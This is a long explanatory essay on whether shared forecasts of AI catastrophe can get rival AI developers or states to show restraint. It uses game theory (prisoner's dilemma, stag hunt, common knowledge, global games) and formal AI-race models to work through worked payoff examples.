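# Can shared catastrophe forecasts persuade rival AI developers to cooperate?

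## How a forecast could change what rivals do

Some contests endanger everyone who takes part. Two states that build up nuclear arsenals may both be destroyed in a war between them, and two companies that build ever more capable AI systems may both suffer if one loses control of its system. Such damage is a shared loss, meaning that it falls on all the rivals, whichever of them causes it. Scientists, governments and companies have tried for decades to forecast shared losses, often hoping that a rival who foresees the same disaster will hold back. Both history and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, bear on whether that hope is reasonable.

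In the simplest case, two AI companies are in a race, and each gains by being first, which tempts it to spend less on safety. Both read the same forecast that continued racing carries a serious chance of a disaster that would ruin them both. Whether either company slows down depends at least as much on what it thinks the other made of the forecast, and on what the other is likely to do next, as on how accurate or frightening the forecast is.

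### Published, accepted and jointly built forecasts

A shared forecast is a prediction of disaster, from a model, a simulation or a joint assessment, that two or more rivals help to build or accept. In the weakest form of sharing, one side publishes the forecast and the other receives it. Strictly speaking, that forecast isn't shared until the rival accepts it, and the rival has an obvious reason to distrust it, since the publisher stands to gain a good deal if the warning slows its competitors.

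Both sides treat an accepted forecast as true, whoever wrote it, although a government may endorse the headline and doubt every number behind it. With a jointly built forecast, people from both sides choose the assumptions and run the model together, so each side knows how the result came about and has watched the other side reach it. Such cases are hard to learn from because rivals seldom build models together unless relations between them are already tolerable.

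### Two games that look alike

The same forecast can reach rivals in two different situations, and Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, gives numbers for both. Two players, which may be companies or countries, each choose between racing and restraint. Racing means starting a process in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. A player who races gains a benefit worth 1 but also causes an expected damage, *r*, which hits both players equally. Conitzer at first assumes that two racers do twice the damage of one. With *r* at 3/4, the payoffs are as follows, with company A's first in each cell.

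| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 0, 0 | −3/4, 1/4 |
| **A races** | 1/4, −3/4 | −1/2, −1/2 |

If B holds back, A gets 0 for restraint and 1/4 for racing. If B races, A gets −3/4 for restraint and −1/2 for racing. A does better to race either way, and so does B, so both end up with −1/2 when they could have had 0 by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story, told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), in which two prisoners in separate cells each do better to confess whatever the other does, but both fare worse than if both had kept silent. Joint racing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no player can gain by changing its own move alone.

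Both companies may believe every word of the forecast and still race, because the predicted damage is already in the table.

Conitzer then drops the assumption that risks add up. Perhaps such processes either always end in catastrophe or never do, and nobody yet knows which. A second racer would then add nothing to the danger, and with *r* at 3/2 the table changes.

| | B shows restraint | B races |
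|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 0, 0 | −3/2, −1/2 |
| **A races** | −1/2, −3/2 | −1/2, −1/2 |

Now A's best move depends on B. If B holds back, A gets 0 from restraint and −1/2 from racing; if B races, A gets −3/2 from restraint and −1/2 from racing. There are two Nash equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing, and both players prefer joint restraint. This kind of coordination game is called a stag hunt, after a fable about hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Conitzer prefers a story about a duplex whose walls may be extremely flammable. Either tenant's candles could burn down the whole house, and a tenant whose neighbour already lights candles may as well enjoy some too.

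A's payoff from racing is −1/2 whatever B does. Its payoff from restraint is 0 if B also holds back and −3/2 if B races. A should therefore hold back only if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above two thirds. For any *r* above 1, that chance must exceed 1/*r*, so a forecast of greater damage lowers the trust that restraint requires. At an *r* of 3, for example, any chance above one third is enough.

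The level of predicted damage also matters in the additive version, but differently. Below 1/2, both players are better off if both race. Between 1/2 and 1, they face the prisoner's dilemma. Above 1, racing is a mistake even for a purely selfish player. So a forecast can change which game the rivals are playing if it moves their estimates far enough. It also has to show whether two dangerous projects are much worse than one.

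People disagree about which of these games describes AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents a prisoner's dilemma table as the picture that advocates of racing to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work) have in mind. It rejects that picture, arguing that racing raises several risks, has a smaller upside than its advocates suppose, and makes opponents more likely to race. Others think the temptation to race is real. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), an actor who expects to win might rationally prefer the race to any outcome with shared gains, although a hasty winner would face the same danger of losing control as everyone else. Much of this disagreement is about the size of *r*, which a forecast is supposed to estimate.

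### Knowing, and knowing that the other knows

In the coordination game, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so it matters how the forecast reached them. If each read it privately, each knows of the danger but doesn't know that the other does. *Common Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a similar example. Every student in a class may know that the instructor will be late but think she is the only one who knows. The students then have mutual knowledge, which means only that each of them knows the fact. If one student mentions it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but it becomes common knowledge: each student now knows that the others know, knows that they know she knows, and so on without end.

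The economist Ariel Rubinstein imagined two friends who want to meet at one of two restaurants, where going alone to the wrong one would be bad for either of them. Their e-mail programs confirm each message and each confirmation, but each e-mail has a small chance of getting lost. He proved that after any finite number of confirmations, rational players will choose as if no one had written at all. Rubinstein remarked that one would expect real people to behave differently.

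A conspicuous public event can create common knowledge, which no series of private messages can do. People seem to infer this knowledge directly from the event instead of working through each layer of beliefs about beliefs. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026), participants watched videos of two security guards who saw a coffee spill, either in plain view of each other or while each hid behind a bookshelf. Participants then judged whether the guards could have a belief about each other's beliefs with eighteen layers. 89.5% agreed that they could when the guards were in plain view, compared with 17.5% when they were hidden.

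Common knowledge also changes what people do, though by how much is less certain. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and colleagues, 2014), participants played butchers and bakers who could work alone for a sure profit or together for a possibly larger one, which they would receive only if their partner made the same choice. According to Thomas in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), about 15% tried to cooperate when they had private knowledge of the larger profit, about 50% when they also knew that their partner knew, and 85% when a loudspeaker had announced it to both. A 2019 replication with 247 participants, listed in FORRT's online atlas of replications under the original paper's title, found a much smaller gap in the same direction: 39% at the lowest level of knowledge and 70% with common knowledge. Both studies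 tested cooperation for small gains, which is quite different from rivals cooperating to avoid a ruinous loss.

The idea has nonetheless gained support among people who build AI. In Pacing the Frontier (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI capability gains so that safety work can keep up. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

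### Four conditions

For a shared forecast to bring about restraint, four things seem to be necessary, or nearly so:

1. Belief: each side believes the forecast.
2. Belief about the rival: each side believes that the other believes it.
3. Payoff: restraint leaves each side better off, given what the other will probably do.
4. Verification: each side can see whether the other keeps to its restraint.

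Common knowledge requires each rival to hold beliefs about what the other believes, then beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. A historian can sometimes show what one government thought another believed, but hardly anyone could document a tenth layer of such beliefs.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. In Conitzer's duplex, suppose a surveyor reports that the walls may be highly flammable. Both tenants appear to accept the report, but each privately thinks the surveyor is trying to get more work, so both keep using candles. Only belief is missing in this case, since each tenant thinks the other believes the report, both would in fact benefit if they gave up candles, and each can see the other's windows.

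Rivals may fail to cooperate because they hold mistaken beliefs about each other. De Freitas and colleagues give the example of residents of an apartment building who each watch an act of vandalism through a crack in the drapes. Suppose every resident would gladly go down to the courtyard if the others came too and she could see them arrive. Each stays indoors because she thinks she is the only witness.

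David Hume's eighteenth-century example of two farmers does not meet the payoff condition. Their corn ripens a day apart, and each needs the other's help to harvest it. Both know that they will lose their crops without help, each knows that the other knows this, and each can watch the other work. But the farmer who gets help today has no reason to return it tomorrow. His neighbour expects this, so he doesn't help, and both lose their harvests.

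Cooperation is fragile when people can't check whether others are cooperating. Suppose a single polluter could spoil a lake, so the residents agree to take their rubbish to a landfill, and each is willing to do so as long as the others do. Because anyone can dump rubbish at night, nobody can tell whether cloudy water is due to cheating or rain, and those who suspect cheating see little point in driving to the landfill. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar weakness in a model of two AI firms. If a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a time, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that stops pacing itself can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

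In practice the conditions affect one another. Rivals who meet repeatedly and can see each other's moves may reward restraint and punish racing, so verification can make restraint the better choice where racing would otherwise win out. A forecast can convince each side of the danger and, if both accept it openly, show each that the other is convinced. It can also make restraint more attractive by raising the damage both expect from racing. But it can't provide the inspectors and monitoring equipment that verification needs.

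### What would count as influence

There is little evidence on whether any of this happens. The cases are few, and nobody can compare the Cold War with one in which scientists never published the forecast of nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Laboratory games do have control groups, but their players risk only small amounts of money.

A shared forecast is rarely the only cause of cooperation. When the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September 2026, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, fear of a common disaster was one possible motive. Fudenberg and Koh note a different worry among critics, that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms. Causation can also run backwards, since governments that have half decided to cooperate are the most likely to commission a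 joint model, which then gets the credit for the agreement.

A forecast should count as having changed a rival's behaviour only if the rival departs from its earlier course and the change can be traced to the forecast. A company that postpones a scheduled training run meets the first condition, as does a state that does not build a weapon it had budgeted for. The second condition requires minutes or memos from the time that cite the forecast as a reason, ideally from people who had leaned the other way until they saw it. Memoirs are weaker evidence, because politicians may prefer to remember being persuaded by science when the real reason was the budget.

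Speeches and signed statements do not pass this test. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a company that means to race gets 1/4 if its rival holds back and −1/2 if its rival races too. It gains by talking the rival into restraint, so there is little reason to believe its promises. In the coordination game, a company that means to race gets −1/2 either way and has nothing to gain by lying, so its promises are more credible, but outsiders seldom know which game the companies are in. Speeches and signatures can still be evidence that rivals believe a forecast and know of each other's belief. A treaty does pass the test once its limits bind someone who would otherwise have gone further.

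Companies can sometimes change course without a treaty. Huamani and Chan (2026) observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading AI startups could, in theory, slow development of their models at any time. Decisions that require little sacrifice, such as pausing a project that was already failing, are harder to judge. They depart from the company's earlier plans on paper, but only its internal records can show whether it gave anything up.

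## What common knowledge of a shared loss does to an arms race

Suppose two rivals fully meet the first two conditions, so the danger is common knowledge between them. Since the 1950s, game theorists have studied what such rivals do, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind. A small game makes their answers easier to follow.

### Two developers and a loss of size D

In this illustrative game with invented numbers, two AI developers each decide whether to wait or to deploy a powerful new system. If one or both deploy, there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which each loses an amount *D*, so each expects to lose 0.1*D*. If both wait, each earns 5 from a safer product later. A developer that deploys alone takes the whole market, worth 9. If both deploy, they split it and get 4.5 each.

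| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 5, 5 | −0.1*D*, 9 − 0.1*D* |
| **A deploys** | 9 − 0.1*D*, −0.1*D* | 4.5 − 0.1*D*, 4.5 − 0.1*D* |

With *D* at 20, A gets 7 by deploying against a rival that waits, which is better than the 5 it gets if both wait. Against a rival that deploys, A gets 2.5 by deploying and −2 by waiting. So A deploys either way, as does B, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Joint waiting becomes an equilibrium only when 5 is more than 9 − 0.1*D*, so *D* has to exceed 40. At 100, a developer that deploys while its rival waits gets −1 instead of 5, so it does better by waiting too.

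Joint deployment, however, remains an equilibrium at any value of *D*. If B deploys, A gets −0.1*D* by waiting and 4.5 − 0.1*D* by deploying. A bears the same expected loss either way, so deploying leaves it 4.5 better off.

A's best choice therefore depends on *p*, the chance that B waits. On average, waiting brings A 5*p* − 0.1*D*(1 − *p*), and deploying brings A 9*p* + 4.5(1 − *p*) − 0.1*D*. Waiting is better when *p* is greater than 4.5/(0.1*D* + 0.5).

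| Loss *D* | Chance that the rival waits must exceed |
|---|---|
| 40 | 100% |
| 60 | 69% |
| 85 | 50% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 4.5% |

As in Conitzer's duplex, a forecast of a worse disaster reduces the trust needed for restraint but doesn't remove the need for it. A developer that fully accepts a *D* of 100 but thinks there is only a 30% chance that B will wait expects −5.5 from waiting and −4.15 from deploying, so it is right to deploy. If it thought the chance was 60%, it would expect −1 from waiting and −2.8 from deploying, so it would wait, even though its opinion of the danger hadn't changed.

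A's estimate of the chance that B waits depends in turn on what A thinks B made of the forecast. If B dismissed it and puts *D* at 20, B will deploy. So if A thinks it 60% likely that B dismissed the forecast, A can put the chance that B waits at no more than 40%, and A deploys too. B may have accepted the forecast and have the same worry about A. Common knowledge of the forecast would end these worries, but it would still leave two equilibria, one in which both developers wait and one in which both deploy because each correctly expects the other to. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches the same result in a more general model of two countries. A large enough shared loss turns the dilemma into a coordination game, but joint acceleration remains an equilibrium.

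### Schelling's burglar

The economist Thomas Schelling did much to bring this way of thinking into nuclear strategy. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he treated pure conflict, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, as a special case that would hardly arise even in war, except in a war of extermination. He used "winning" to mean gaining by one's own values, which a state can do by avoiding damage that would hurt both itself and its enemy.

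Rivals with such a common interest can still destroy each other. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot. Schelling asked whether two rational players could fall into a spiral in which each one's fear increases the other's.

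His first model suggested that fears of surprise attack could not multiply. In his worked example, peace is worth 1 to each side. A surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and simultaneous attacks are worth 0 to both. He then gave each side a fixed chance of attacking against its own interest, through madness or by accident, and let both sides know both chances. With a 20% chance on each side, a side that plans for peace expects 0.64 and a side that plans to attack expects 0.4, so both plan for peace. With an 80% chance, the figures are 0.04 and 0.1, so both attack. Below the dividing line of 50%, the fears don't multiply, because each side can see that the other has too little reason to strike first.

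The two developers are in much the same position. With *D* at 100, each can tolerate a chance of up to 57% that the other will deploy out of recklessness alone. If both know that the true chance is 10%, neither needs to worry that the other will deploy out of fear. Schelling got this result by assuming that both sides could plainly see the chances of irrational attack, which real rivals can rarely arrange.

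He did find spirals once he changed how the players behave. If the burglar and the householder act on nerves instead of calculation, each becomes likelier to shoot as the other looks likelier to. Governments that do calculate can get into similar trouble through their warning systems. A government that fears attack sets its system to react to weaker evidence, which raises the chance that it will retaliate against a false alarm. The enemy sees this danger and makes its own system more sensitive. Each adjustment is sensible on its own, but both sides end up less safe than if they had kept their systems less sensitive. An AI developer that watched its rival for signs of a secret launch would face the same choice between reacting too late and racing in response to a false alarm.

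As a remedy, Schelling suggested that the richer side might do well to pay for improvements to its enemy's warning system, much as a businessman who shares a vault with a distrustful partner should buy the partner a padlock if he can't afford one. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), a 1960 essay reprinted in *Dædalus*, Schelling argued that such help is itself a kind of defence policy, because military cooperation with a potential enemy can improve a country's own military position.

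### The security dilemma

Schelling's players fear a sudden attack, while the political scientist Robert Jervis was concerned with states that gradually alarm one another by trying to be safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) defined the dilemma as the fact that many of the ways a state makes itself more secure make other states less secure. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, so it threatened Germany whatever the British intended.

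Jervis argued that players in a stag hunt or a repeated prisoner's dilemma are more likely to cooperate when mutual cooperation brings more, exploiting the other side brings less, mutual defection does more harm, and a side that cooperates alone loses less. Anything that leads each side to expect the other to cooperate also helps.

Judged against that list, a forecast of shared loss gives developers reasons both to hold back and to race. When *D* rises from 20 to 100 in the developers' game, the payoff from deploying alone falls from 7 to −1 and the payoff from joint deployment falls from 2.5 to −5.5, and both changes favour restraint. But the payoff from waiting while a rival deploys also falls, from −2 to −10, and Jervis thought that fear of this outcome drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. His example was the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of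 a crash programme believed that the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, and so could hold back. Advocates thought that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain, so their more alarming forecast was an argument for racing.

Jervis also noticed that very high losses can produce the game of Chicken, in which mutual defiance is the worst outcome for both sides. This can happen to the developers too. Suppose that two deployments together carry a 30% chance of disaster, while one still carries 10%, and that *D* is 30. A developer that deploys alone gets 6 and leaves its rival with −3, and if both deploy, each gets −4.5. Each now wants to deploy if the other waits, and to wait if the other deploys. A developer that can convince its rival that it will deploy no matter what gets the 6. Jervis listed pretending not to understand the situation as one tactic for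 such contests, and a developer could use it by scoffing at the forecast in public while privately believing it. Even when both developers accept the forecast, the one that is less frightened, or better at pretending, can then exploit it.

When each side will cooperate if it expects the other to, Jervis saw two ways to make trust easier. Inspection gives early warning of cheating. Splitting one large agreement into many small ones limits what either side can lose at each step and lets each see how the other behaved before continuing. By this reasoning, two developers would do better to agree to a series of short pauses than to a single long one.

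### Almost common knowledge

Schelling's calm result depends on common knowledge. Even if rivals know a great deal about each other's knowledge, missing only the last layers can change the outcome. The standard example is Rubinstein's story of two friends whose e-mail programs automatically confirm every message. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* calls them Lizzi and Joanna. There is a 51% chance that restaurant A is the right one tonight and a 49% chance that it is B, and only Lizzi finds out which. If it is B, her computer sends Joanna a message, and the confirmations continue until an e-mail gets lost. Suppose that one e-mail in a hundred gets lost, and that the harm of sitting alone at B is greater than the benefit of meeting there.

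If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, A is right and she goes to A. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, either Lizzi's computer sent no message, which happens 51% of the time, or it sent one that got lost, which happens 0.49% of the time. Joanna is therefore about 99% sure that A is right, and she goes there.

Now suppose that Lizzi's computer has sent exactly one message, so she knows that B is right but has received no confirmation. Either her message was lost (a 1% chance), or it arrived and Joanna's confirmation was lost (a 0.99% chance). The first is slightly more likely, and in that case Joanna knows nothing and goes to A. Lizzi therefore has a slightly more than even chance of being alone at B, so she goes to A as well. If Joanna's computer has sent one confirmation, she can reason the same way about Lizzi, and she goes to A. Each further confirmation leaves its sender with the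 same slightly more than even chance that the other stopped one step earlier, so both go to A even after twenty confirmations.

According to *Faulty Communication*, the conclusion still holds when the timing of the messages is more realistic, and also when more than two players meet publicly but never all together.

But the e-mail argument works only if a player gives up when they think the other's cooperation is slightly less likely than not. In the developers' game, that depends on *D*. When *D* is 60, waiting requires a 69% chance that the rival waits, so a developer who puts the chance at a little under 50% deploys, and private assurances between the two companies fail however many they exchange. When *D* is 100, waiting requires only a 43% chance, so a little under 50% is enough, and a single private message about the danger can support joint waiting. The outcome changes at a *D* of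 85, where waiting requires exactly a 50% chance.

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) defines a global game as one in which chance draws the payoffs and each player observes them with a small private error. It shows that in games with two players and two choices, as the errors shrink towards zero, players who reason step by step must choose the risk-dominant action. In a symmetric game, according to MIT lecture notes, this is the action that is best against a rival who is equally likely to do either thing. For the developers, this gives the same dividing line as before: deploy when *D* is below 85 and wait when it is above.

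The reasoning starts from the extreme cases and spreads to the others. Suppose each developer has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of *D*. A developer whose estimate is below 40 deploys whatever it expects the rival to do. One at 41 needs to be 98% sure that the rival will wait, and it can't be, since the rival's estimate may well be 39, so it deploys. One at 43 needs to be 94% sure, but rivals at 41 deploy, so it deploys too. The same reasoning applies to higher estimates until 85, where a developer needs to be only 50% sure and thinks the rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. Morris and Yildiz, in *Crises*, trace the theorem to this belief about whose estimate is higher.

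If *D* is between 40 and 85, joint waiting would be an equilibrium if both developers knew *D* exactly and commonly, but tiny private doubts destroy it. Above 85, the theorem implies that both would wait, but only with an extra assumption. The argument in Morris and Shin's *Global Games* (2000) requires that, at very low and very high losses, a player's best choice doesn't depend on the other's. The developers' game meets this condition only when the loss is low, because deploying is always the best response to a rival that deploys. The full result also requires some loss so great that a developer would wait even if its rival deployed, perhaps because a second deployment would add at least a little to the danger.

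A public forecast matters here because it can become common knowledge. Morris and Shin use this property of public news to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers state the obvious. Each trader learns something from an announcement about what other traders now believe, in addition to whatever they learn about the economy. Critics of the theory have shown that public information can also bring back several equilibria. Morris and Shin (2007) acknowledge this criticism in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, and accept that the single outcome depends on how precise private information is compared with public information. Developers who put *D* at 60 would welcome the return of several equilibria, since joint waiting would again be possible, though not guaranteed.

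### A small chance of a determined racer

In global games, the rivals are unsure about the danger. Rivals may instead be unsure about each other's preferences, and a forecast does much less to reduce that uncertainty. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, studied two countries that each decide whether to build new weapons. In their model, nearly all governments prefer that nobody builds and would build only out of fear that the other will, but a few would build regardless. Neither government knows which type it faces.

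Invented numbers can illustrate their mathematics. Suppose a government loses 12 if it is unarmed against an armed rival and gains 0.1 if it is the only one armed. The cost of arming is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and each government knows only its own. The 1% of governments with a cost below 0.1 arm whatever their rival does. For a government with a cost of 0.2, arming therefore avoids a 1% chance of losing 12, which is worth 0.12, and offers a 99% chance of gaining 0.1. These benefits total nearly 0.22, so it arms. So does every government with a cost below about 0.22, or 2.2% of them. Repeating the reasoning raises the share to 3.6%, then 5.3%, and eventually to all governments, including those that have a cost of 9 and would prefer that neither side arm.

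Baliga and Sjöström give the condition under which a tiny minority of governments eager to arm leads all the others to arm. Let *d* be the cost of being unarmed against an armed rival, and *F*(*c*) the share of governments whose cost of arming is *c* or less. An arms race is certain if *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* for every possible *c*, because each government then has reason to arm if it expects all those with lower costs to do so. Arming stops spreading this way when too few governments have low costs. For example, if *d* were 12 and only 2% of governments had costs below 5, a government with a cost of exactly 5 would face an expected loss of 0.24 from staying unarmed, far less than the cost of arming.

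They found that talk can stop the spiral even if nothing binds governments to what they say. In their equilibrium, each government calls itself a dove or a hawk before deciding whether to arm. Most governments are reluctant to arm and call themselves doves. The few that are determined to arm lie and say the same. Those in between, who mainly want to match the other side, call themselves hawks. Two hawks don't arm, because each has learned that the other isn't determined to arm regardless. A hawk and a dove both arm. Two doves usually stay unarmed, because the governments most easily frightened into arming have identified themselves as hawks, so fear no longer spreads to the rest. A sincere dove occasionally meets a liar and is left unarmed against an armed rival. But if determined governments are rare enough, talk can cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

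Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler as an example of this kind of liar. In the 1935 naval accord, he agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of British strength but did not mean to comply. Talk still does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, so conciliatory statements could make a difference for the two developers only when *D* is above 40.

Another of their results, which may matter more in practice, is that the fear cannot spread if one player's preferences are common knowledge. So a developer that convincingly opened its plans and finances to inspection might calm a race even if its rival disclosed nothing. Outsiders can also do harm, and Baliga and Sjöström later examined how a third party can manipulate two such players.

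### Why real rivals can go on disagreeing

All of this assumes that rivals can come to hold the same view of the danger. A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann seems to imply that they will. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their revised probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those revised probabilities are equal, even if each person has seen evidence that the other has not. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage that Econlib (2015) reproduces, explain that this is because knowing someone's opinion gives you a summary of everything that person knows.

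Suppose two companies both start with a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that a planned system would cause a disaster. Company A's tests multiply the odds by nine, which brings A to 50%. Company B's tests divide them by three, which brings B to about 4%. The companies then tell each other these figures. Each knows where the other started, so each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. If the tests were independent, both companies multiply the original odds by nine and divide by three, and so reach 25% without sharing any test results.

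The theorem fails if A and B started with different prior probabilities of catastrophe. Suppose B started at 1%, because its engineers have always thought such disasters far-fetched. After A and B have shared all their evidence, A is at 25% and B at about 3%. With a loss of 100, B expects to lose only 3, less than the 4 needed to remove the temptation to deploy alone. A therefore believes they are in a coordination game, while B believes they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and exchanging more data will not resolve the disagreement.

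Rival developers have reasons to misreport their forecasts, whether to frighten a competitor into waiting or to keep regulators calm. An announced 25% may not be a company's real estimate, and if the real estimates aren't common knowledge, Aumann's theorem doesn't apply. Even if the companies agreed on a probability, they might not agree on what to do, since they may value the market or the loss differently. A jointly built forecast therefore seems more promising than an exchange of numbers, because the builders can at least find out where their starting assumptions differ.

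### Whether leaders reason this way

Few heads of government or chief executives have used a payoff table, and fewer have traced a rival's beliefs through many layers. Schelling warned that assuming rational behaviour might produce either a good approximation of reality or a caricature. According to *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, most conflicts that scholars describe as a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt don't really fit either game. John Strachey, who had been Britain's defence minister after the war, gave the sceptics some support when he told Schelling that until he read *The Strategy of Conflict* he had not understood that a conflict could be non-zero-sum in its structure. He had thought of conflict and common interest as separate things that might exist side by side.

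Part of the reply is that the results don't require much reasoning. Morris and Shin point out that in many global games a player can reach the equilibrium choice by assuming complete ignorance of what the others will do and picking the best action on that basis. An executive who treats the rival's decision as a coin toss will wait when *D* is above 85 and deploy when it is below, as the theorem predicts. The butchers and bakers who cooperated after a loudspeaker announcement probably took a shortcut too. Schelling's nervous burglar can end up in a spiral of fear without knowing any theory.

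Officials sometimes rank outcomes much as a game theorist would. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He left out the case in which neither side built one, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. A forecast that both governments accepted might at least have drawn their attention to that case.

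The coin-toss shortcut has a limit because leaders often know a lot about their rivals, or believe they do. Jervis observed that a state predisposed to see another as an adversary reacts more strongly and quickly to the other's actions. A developer that is 98% sure its competitor will deploy should also deploy, even if *D* is 1,000.

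## Models of AI races in which the disaster is shared

Researchers have built formal models of AI races since 2013, and the models differ on whether a worse forecast slows anyone down. In several, a large enough shared loss makes restraint stable, but in one the size of the loss makes no difference. Most of these differences come from assumptions about what a rival will do if a developer holds back.

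### Knowing a rival's strength and knowing the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and most later models start from it. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. A winner whose AI works gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. A team that loses to a rival's working AI gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

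Suppose there are two teams, with capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know about capability | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 19% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 23% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's stays fully safe, because cutting safety would gain it no more from a likelier win than it would lose from a likelier disaster. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When both teams know both capabilities, the weaker one is tempted to cut safety to catch up, and the stronger one must cut safety too if its lead is small. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a team that is ahead by 0.2 accepts an 80% chance of disaster.

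Complete ignorance is always the safest state in the model, but which of the other two is riskier depends on the parameters. If capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know both teams' capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) also studies how incomplete information about rivals' capabilities affects spending on safety. Abraham and colleagues list it among the papers showing that changes in who knows what can promote cooperation.

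The results above concern how strong the rivals are. A shared forecast of how bad the disaster would be has the opposite effect in the same model. Suppose both teams have an enmity of 1, meaning they think losing to a rival would be as bad as the disaster. They then accept a forecast that puts the disaster twice as far below victory as they had thought. Losing to a rival now lies halfway between disaster and victory, so enmity falls to 0.5 on the model's scale. The teams move from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one, and the danger falls by nearly half.

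Two companies that want to build a forecast together would therefore do well to share evidence of how AI systems fail without revealing how close each is to building the next one. This is hard because a test that shows a new system behaving dangerously usually also shows what the system can do.

### How large the loss has to be

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The country that develops AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*.

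Suppose being first is worth *A* to a country and being second is worth *B*. If both countries show restraint, each has a 0.5 chance of being first. A country that accelerates against a restrained rival raises its chance to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but adds *c* to its own expected loss from disaster. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16, so joint restraint is an equilibrium once *c* is above 16. The forecast loss only has to exceed the part of the first-mover advantage that acceleration can be expected to win, which here is 16 out of 80.

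As in the earlier game between two developers, a country whose rival accelerates loses *c* whatever it does, so joint acceleration remains an equilibrium however large *c* is.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives. Until it does, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI products. If the chance of arrival is 10% a round, and a country that accelerates alone earns 1 more per round than it would under joint restraint, the same calculation requires *c* to be above 25 instead of 16. If the careful pace earns more in the meantime, a smaller *c* is enough. These interim returns matter for companies because a faster developer normally has better products to sell long before anyone reaches AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain if the wait is likely to be long, joint restraint pays better in the meantime than joint acceleration,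 and each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other does.

### How the loss can cancel out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion: the size of the shared loss has no effect on when rivals deploy. The argument takes only a few lines. Two players are close to deploying an AGI worth *V*. Deployment costs *I*. The system is safe with probability π, and otherwise both players lose *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

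- Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

A player deploys when leading is better than following. Both payoffs include the term (1 − π)*D*, so the difference between them is π*V* − *I*. The player deploys when *V* is above *I*/π, whatever the size of *D*.

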